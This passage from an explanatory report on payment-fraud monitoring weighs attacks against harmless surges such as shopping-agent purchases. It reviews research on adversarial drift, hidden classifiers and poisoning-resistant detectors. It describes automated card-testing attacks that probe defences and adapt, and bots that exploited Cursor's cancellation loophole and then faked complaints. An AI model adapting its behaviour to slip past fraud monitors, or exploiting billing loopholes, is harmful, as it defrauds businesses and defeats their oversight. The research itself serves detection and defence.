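**Outside events.** A surge is more likely to be harmless if it coincides with a product launch or an agent platform's announcement, especially if the payments are for the new product or come from that platform. But criminals can also attack during a sale, so the shop should check whether the event explains the details of the surge, such as which products people are buying, as well as its timing.

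**Extra identity checks.** In the first section's game shop example, asking ten randomly chosen cardholders was enough to tell an attack from a harmless surge. The shop can make a similar check without phone calls by sending a random sample of the new payments through 3-D Secure, which has the card's bank verify the buyer. Results can arrive within minutes.

An honest agent may fail a CAPTCHA just as a malicious bot would, so failing one does little to distinguish them. Customers who have left the shopping to an agent may miss a request from their bank, so the shop should count unanswered requests separately from denials.

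Card testers can see which payments succeed and which are blocked, and change their behaviour in response. In Bizcommunity's *How AI in fraud is turning banks' own defenses against them*, Andries Maritz of the security company Entersekt describes automated attacks that probe a bank's defences and adjust details such as timing and device characteristics according to the responses.

After a shop blocks a suspicious pattern, it can check whether the sender adapts. If it blocks five devices and 20 new ones start sending the same payments ten minutes later, an attack becomes more likely. A faulty program would probably repeat the same request. Honest customers might try another card, but they would not all change devices at once. A shopping agent is harder to judge, because its operator may have programmed it to try a different route after a failure.

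Complaints after a block can be misleading too. At the Stripe event, Jacob Witt of the programming-tool company Cursor said some users avoided paying by cancelling requests just before they finished and keeping the code. Cursor had treated cancellations as errors and did not charge for them. When it closed this loophole, it received so many complaints on its forum that it nearly reversed the decision. It then realised that only someone who repeatedly cancelled at the last moment would have noticed the free requests, and concluded that bots were behind the complaints.

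### One update, with numbers

Bayes' rule combines such evidence into a probability for each cause:

updated chance of a cause = prior chance × likelihood / sum of these products for all causes

The prior chance of a cause is the shop's estimate before it sees the new evidence. The likelihood is how often that evidence appears when a given cause is present. Suppose the shop estimates from past alarms that there is a 20% chance of an attack, a 70% chance of a harmless change and a 10% chance of a software fault. It then finds that most of the new payments come from five devices, which it estimates happens in 60% of attacks, 2% of harmless changes and 5% of software faults.

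| Cause | Prior chance | Likelihood | Product | Updated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 20% | 0.60 | 0.120 | 86% |
| Harmless change | 70% | 0.02 | 0.014 | 10% |
| Software fault | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 4% |

The products add up to 0.139, so the chance of an attack is 0.120/0.139, or about 86%. It rises so much because the pattern is 30 times as common in attacks as in harmless surges.

This ratio would be wrong if the shop's customers often shared devices or servers. A large company might send all its employees' purchases through the few servers that connect its network to the internet, and an agent platform could have the same effect. If 40% of the shop's harmless surges came from five or fewer apparent devices, the likelihood for a harmless change would be 0.40 instead of 0.02.

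The likelihoods change again if valid signatures show that the five devices belong to a registered agent platform. Few attacks would come from such a platform, so the likelihood for an attack might fall to 0.05.

| What the shop knows | Attack | Harmless change | Fault | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its customers rarely share devices | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Its customers often use shared gateways | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 30% |
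| The devices belong to a registered agent platform | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3% |

If the other numbers stay as they are in the first row, an attack is no longer the most likely explanation once the likelihood for a harmless change exceeds about 0.17.

Suppose banks also decline 70% of the new payments, and a decline rate this high occurs in 50% of attacks, 2% of harmless surges and 30% of faults. The chance of an attack then rises from 30% to 89% for the shop whose customers use shared gateways. For the registered platform, it rises from 3% to 41%, so the shop should still run its usual fraud checks on signed payments.

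The shop can multiply likelihoods in this way only if each piece of evidence adds something new. Five devices usually have about five internet addresses, so the addresses add almost nothing. If the shop treated them as separate evidence with the same likelihoods, the calculated chance of an attack in the first row would wrongly rise from 86% to 99%.

The likelihoods may be little more than guesses. A shop that has recorded only 12 harmless surges, none of them from so few devices, cannot be sure that the true rate is 2%. A common cautious estimate adds one imaginary surge with the pattern and one without it, which gives 1/14, or about 7%. The chance of an attack in the first row would then fall from 86% to 69%. Surges recorded before shopping agents became common are also a poor guide to how often honest payments now come from shared servers.

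## Experiments in separating an adversary's drift from natural drift

In the previous section's example, people had to find the evidence about a surge and estimate the likelihoods. Researchers have tried to build monitors that automatically separate an attack from a harmless change. Nearly all of these researchers tested their methods on simulated attacks.

### Drift that responds to the model

Honest customers change how they shop because of holidays, prices or new phones, and seldom because of a fraud model. Criminals, like the card testers in the previous section, adapt to what the company declines. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) calls the result adversarial drift. Only the malicious cases change, and criminals change them to make the deployed model fail. The drift therefore depends on the model, so the same gang could cause different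 drift at two banks with different models.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) defines performative drift as drift caused by a model's own predictions, and calls all other drift intrinsic. Performative drift includes legitimate behavior as well as attacks. For example, if a bank starts approving a certain kind of loan, more people who qualify may apply. Showing that a model caused a change is therefore not enough to show an attack.

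*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* distinguishes two threats to a monitor. In the first, described earlier, fraud changes while the inputs keep their usual distribution. The second is poisoning, where someone plants false data to mislead a model's learning. Poisoning makes monitors that use labels unreliable, especially if the labels come late. Sethi and Kantardzic worked on the first threat, and a 2020 study addressed the second.

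### A hidden second classifier

Sethi and Kantardzic's system, Predict-Detect, trains two classifiers on different inputs. It ranks the inputs by how well each separates malicious from legitimate cases, then assigns them to the classifiers alternately so that both get some of the best ones. Only the visible classifier makes decisions, so an attacker can't learn about the hidden one by watching what the system accepts. The hidden classifier should therefore still flag at least some of the attacks that get past the visible one.

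The monitor tracks how often the two disagree. For each new case, d is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree, and

new D = (1 − 1/N) × old D + (1/N) × d

Here D is a running average that gives older cases less weight, and N sets how slowly that weight declines. The monitor flags possible drift when D is more than three standard deviations from its usual value. The usual value and the standard deviation are both estimated from the training data. Suppose N is 500, D is usually 4% and the standard deviation is 1 percentage point. If an attack raises disagreement among new cases to 30%, D passes the 7% limit after about 60 cases.

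The system then requests labels for the next batch of cases. If the visible classifier's accuracy has fallen significantly, the system confirms the drift and retrains both classifiers. It can keep the old division of inputs or make a new one. A new division usually gives better classifiers, but it may move hidden inputs into the visible classifier, where an attacker could learn about them.

The researchers used four small datasets: artificial data, mouse movements by people and bots, phishing websites, and handwritten digits (0 and 8). From each they built a stream of 20,000 cases, half of them malicious. A simulated attacker studied the visible classifier's decisions and attacked from case 10,000 onwards. The table gives average accuracy over the whole stream, in percent:

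| Method | Artificial | Mouse movements | Phishing | Digits | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model never updated | 74.2 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 71.9 | 0% |
| Monitor of uncertain cases | 74.2 | 73.9 | 68.5 | 71.7 | 0% |
| Hidden classifier, old division kept | 85.4 | 97.4 | 90.1 | 91.8 | 2.5–5% |
| Hidden classifier, new division | 93.7 | 96.5 | 91.3 | 92.9 | 2.5% |
| Monitor of accuracy with every label | 95.7 | 97.7 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 100% |

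The hidden classifier detected the attack on all four datasets and performed nearly as well as a monitor that received every label immediately. It also worked against five attacks in a row, with accuracy between 90.5% and 96.8% when the system made a new division each time. The comparison with the monitor of uncertain cases, an earlier method by the same researchers, is less informative because they designed the simulated attacks to leave that monitor's signal unchanged.

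Dividing the inputs makes the visible classifier less accurate, because it can use only some of them. On the phishing data, a classifier with all the inputs was 96.3% accurate, while the weaker of two classifiers with half each was 92.1%. On four other security datasets, accuracy fell by one percentage point or less. Hiding only 10% of the inputs caused extra false alarms on two of the four test streams, so Sethi and Kantardzic suggest hiding 25% to 50%.

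### What the hidden classifier cannot separate

The legitimate cases in these streams never changed, so every lasting rise in disagreement came from an attack. The experiment therefore could not test whether the monitor can distinguish an attack from a harmless change. It might fail to do so when shopping agents make purchases. Suppose the visible classifier uses the amount and the product, and the hidden one uses the device and the timing. The visible classifier could then accept an agent's honest purchase while the hidden one flags it as suspicious, exactly as they would with an attack. Requesting labels would prevent needless retraining, but it checks only whether accuracy has fallen, which would also happen under ordinary concept drift.

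Payments also contain far less fraud than the test streams. If fraud rises from 0.2% to 0.4% of payments, D can rise by at most 0.2 percentage points, even if the two classifiers disagree about every new fraud. With N at 500 and the classifiers usually disagreeing on 4% of payments, chance alone moves D by about 0.6 points. Raising N to 50,000 cuts this to 0.06 points but makes D respond a hundred times more slowly.

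Disagreement between the classifiers may be more useful for choosing which payments to check. In a test on the artificial data, 5% of cases were malicious, and the system could label only 25 of the 500 cases that followed an alarm. When it chose up to half of those 25 from cases on which the classifiers disagreed, 48% of the labelled cases were malicious, compared with 4% when it chose at random. F1 over the stream was 0.84, compared with 0.66 with random selection.

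### A detector that resists planted data

False labels can mislead a monitor that learns from them. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) considers an attacker who plants false data so that a system adapts to a change that never happened, or fails to adapt to a real one. The paper distinguishes scattered false records from groups of false records that together resemble a real new pattern. The groups are harder to filter out as noise.

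Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses and rebuilds records, as an autoencoder does. But it also rebuilds the label, so it can react when familiar inputs come with an unexpected label:

error = √(sum of squared differences in inputs + sum of squared differences in labels)

Suppose a payment has two inputs, 0.2 and 0.7, and the network rebuilds them as 0.3 and 0.6. It also gives a 90% probability to "genuine" and 10% to "fraud". If the label is "genuine", the error is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 0.2. If the label is "fraud", the error is √(0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.81), or about 1.3.

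The detector averages these errors over batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a trend line to the recent averages. It then tests whether the earlier trend helps predict the next trend, and reports drift if it does not.

Two additions are meant to keep planted records from distorting what the network learns. The first limits the influence of records with extreme losses. For example, if nine records have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 5, the average is 0.59, but capping losses at 1 reduces it to 0.19. The actual method reduces extreme values more smoothly than a cap does. The second addition models noise separately and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

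Both rely on an assumption about size and timing. Korycki and Krawczyk expect planted data to make up a small part of the stream and to come and go, while real drift becomes steadily more common. This assumption doesn't suit payments well, because a real new fraud may account for one payment in a thousand and last a few days. A detector that discounts small groups of strange records could discount the fraud it is supposed to find. A harmless change, such as a move to online shopping, could affect far more payments and would look like real drift.

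### How they measured resistance

Korycki and Krawczyk used 12 data streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records. Six were artificial, and six came from real sources such as physics experiments, sensors and network traffic. None contained payments. They either gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label or inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 records. They paired each detector with the same kind of decision tree and measured the tree's accuracy, reasoning that better drift detection leads to better updates.

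They define the loss of robustness at one level of poisoning as

loss = (accuracy on clean data − accuracy on poisoned data) / accuracy on clean data

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 72% is a relative loss of 0.2, so lower scores should be better, but the paper's tables rank the highest scores as best. The formula for averaging over the five levels also divides by five twice. It could therefore never give a result above 0.2, yet the published scores go up to 0.95. The scores may show the share of accuracy that remained, but the paper does not explain this. It is safer to use them to rank the detectors than to measure how much accuracy each one preserved.

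The new detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both kinds of poisoning. Its average score was 0.82 with scattered false labels and 0.75 with planted groups, compared with 0.66 and 0.46 for the best of five older detectors. It also ranked first when only 5% to 30% of the records had labels. A further test removed the two additions to find out what each contributed. These are the average scores over the 12 streams, combining full and partial labelling:

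| Version | Scattered false labels | Planted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Limit on extreme losses | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Noise model | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The network alone performed about as badly as the older detectors, so the gain came from the additions. However, the researchers did not report how many alarms came from real drift and how many from planted data. A decision tree can stay accurate for reasons unrelated to the detector's alarms. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) makes this objection to drift research in general and argues for testing detectors separately from the models they are paired with.

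### Testing whether the model causes the change

Gower-Winter and colleagues experimented more directly, on the stream itself. Their method, CheckerBoard, overrides the model in some cases and decides by a fixed pattern. For example, it might approve one group of loan applications and refuse another, then swap the groups after 1,000 applications. If applicants respond to decisions, each group should grow while CheckerBoard approves its applications and stop growing once it refuses them, a pattern that a seasonal change would be unlikely to follow.

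No public dataset has known performative drift, so the researchers added it to three real ones. CheckerBoard detected the drift almost every time in data on water quality and loans, unless the effect was very weak. It never detected the drift in the public card payments that Prati and de Faria also used, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. The researchers attribute this failure to the rarity of fraud. Across their experiments, the method also reported performative drift in up to 20% of runs that had none, although they had set its statistical threshold at 1%.

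The researchers also tested both kinds of drift at once. Sudden natural changes did little harm unless they came more often than the swaps. A slow change could still produce a wrong result if a cluster of cases happened to move from one group to the other between swaps.

A payment company would also have to deliberately refuse genuine payments and approve suspected fraud. Companies already approve suspected fraud in the control groups described earlier, but refusing genuine payments would be much harder to justify.

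### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later work has not solved the problem for payments. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested defences against poisoning on data from networks of connected devices. Its drift detector's alarms did not clearly overlap with the records whose labels the researchers had changed. The paper warns against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning.

Another approach is to have a language model judge the cause of the drift, as *Domain Knowledge-Enhanced LLMs for Fraud and Concept Drift Detection* (2025) does for online conversations. A statistical detector first flags a change, and the language model then classifies it as benign, such as a new topic, or adversarial, such as an attempt at manipulation. A conversation gives the model much more information than a card payment does. Even so, *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations* (2025) found that language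 models used as judges tended to mistake legitimate requests for fraud.

*FraudFox* (2026) describes a system that an online retailer uses against fraud. The system treats fraudsters' adaptation and non-adversarial change as separate problems, but the only non-adversarial changes it covers are changes in the retailer's own rules, such as how many payments its investigators can check. The retailer already knows about those changes, so the system does not have to work out which kind of change has occurred.

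Public fraud data may not contain the drift needed for these experiments. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a classifier trained on the early part of a fraud dataset did not get significantly worse on later parts, and a second test also found no concept drift, but the fraud rate fell from 4.3% to 3.1% and then rose to about 3.8%. A method could score well on such data without being tested against an adversary who had changed tactics.

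### Simulated attackers and real ones

Unlike a real gang, Sethi and Kantardzic's attacker starts at a set time, produces half of the traffic, and faces a single model. Korycki and Krawczyk's false labels are random, so they resemble clerical errors more than a planned attack. Neither study's attacker responded to the detector, though real fraudsters can adapt to detectors as well as to fraud models.

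Real attack data solve only part of this problem. Real criminals committed the burst of 206 frauds at Coinbase, but Tan and colleagues tested their system by replaying old payments. The criminals had responded to the controls Coinbase used at the time. If the new system had blocked the first few payments, they might have given up or tried something else, but the replay still contains all 206 frauds. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect it to matter less after a fraud is confirmed, because the company then usually blocks the account.

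A live test doesn't rely on replayed data, but it may still not isolate criminals' response to one model. In Ant International's trial, for example, criminals faced a mixture of three models.

### An attack during a sale

A change can be both adversarial and natural, but these methods mostly try to decide which of the two it is. Suppose an online shop normally receives 100,000 payments a day, and a visible and a hidden classifier disagree on 4% of them. A sale adds 10,000 legitimate payments, of which the classifiers disagree on 10%, while an attack adds 200 payments, of which they disagree on 60%.

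| | Payments | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4.00% |
| Sale only | 110,000 | 5,000 | 4.55% |
| Sale and attack | 110,200 | 5,120 | 4.65% |

The sale accounts for most of the rise, and the attack adds only 0.1 percentage points. A monitor that attributed the whole change to the sale would be correct for 98% of the additional payments but would miss the attack.

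The shop could instead investigate a random sample of the payments on which the classifiers disagree. A sample of 500 would include about 12 payments from the attack, compared with about one if the shop sampled 500 from all payments. This would work only if the hidden classifier still flagged the attack as suspicious and the shop could get the labels quickly.
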